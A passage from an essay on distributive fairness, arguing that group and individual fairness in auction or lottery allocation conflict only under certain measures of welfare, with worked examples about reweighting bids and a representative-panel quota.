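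In an auction, whether group and individual fairness conflict depends on what a bid measures. Suppose again that B's members bid half as much as A's only because they are poorer. If the seller counts their bids double, both groups have scores of 10, 8 and 4. Equally needy people then have equal chances, and each group wins half the time and gets the same benefit, measured by need. The two kinds of fairness conflict here only because the standard measure of group welfare counts dollars. By that measure the lottery is still unfair, because A gets twice as much as B. To equalize the groups' welfare in dollars, the seller would have to multiply B's bids by four, which would give B's top bidder twice the chance of an equally needy bidder in A.

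If B's members bid less because they need the item less, the two bidders with a valuation of 4 really are equals, and any group adjustment treats them unequally. But in that case, the seller no longer has the main reason to make the adjustment.

Group and individual fairness still conflict in principle when the group rule serves a purpose other than the claims of the people competing. For example, the quotas for the road-toll panel meant giving one volunteer 19 times the chance of others with an equal claim to a seat. A better measure of need would not remove that difference, so the organisers have to justify it by what a representative panel does for the public.
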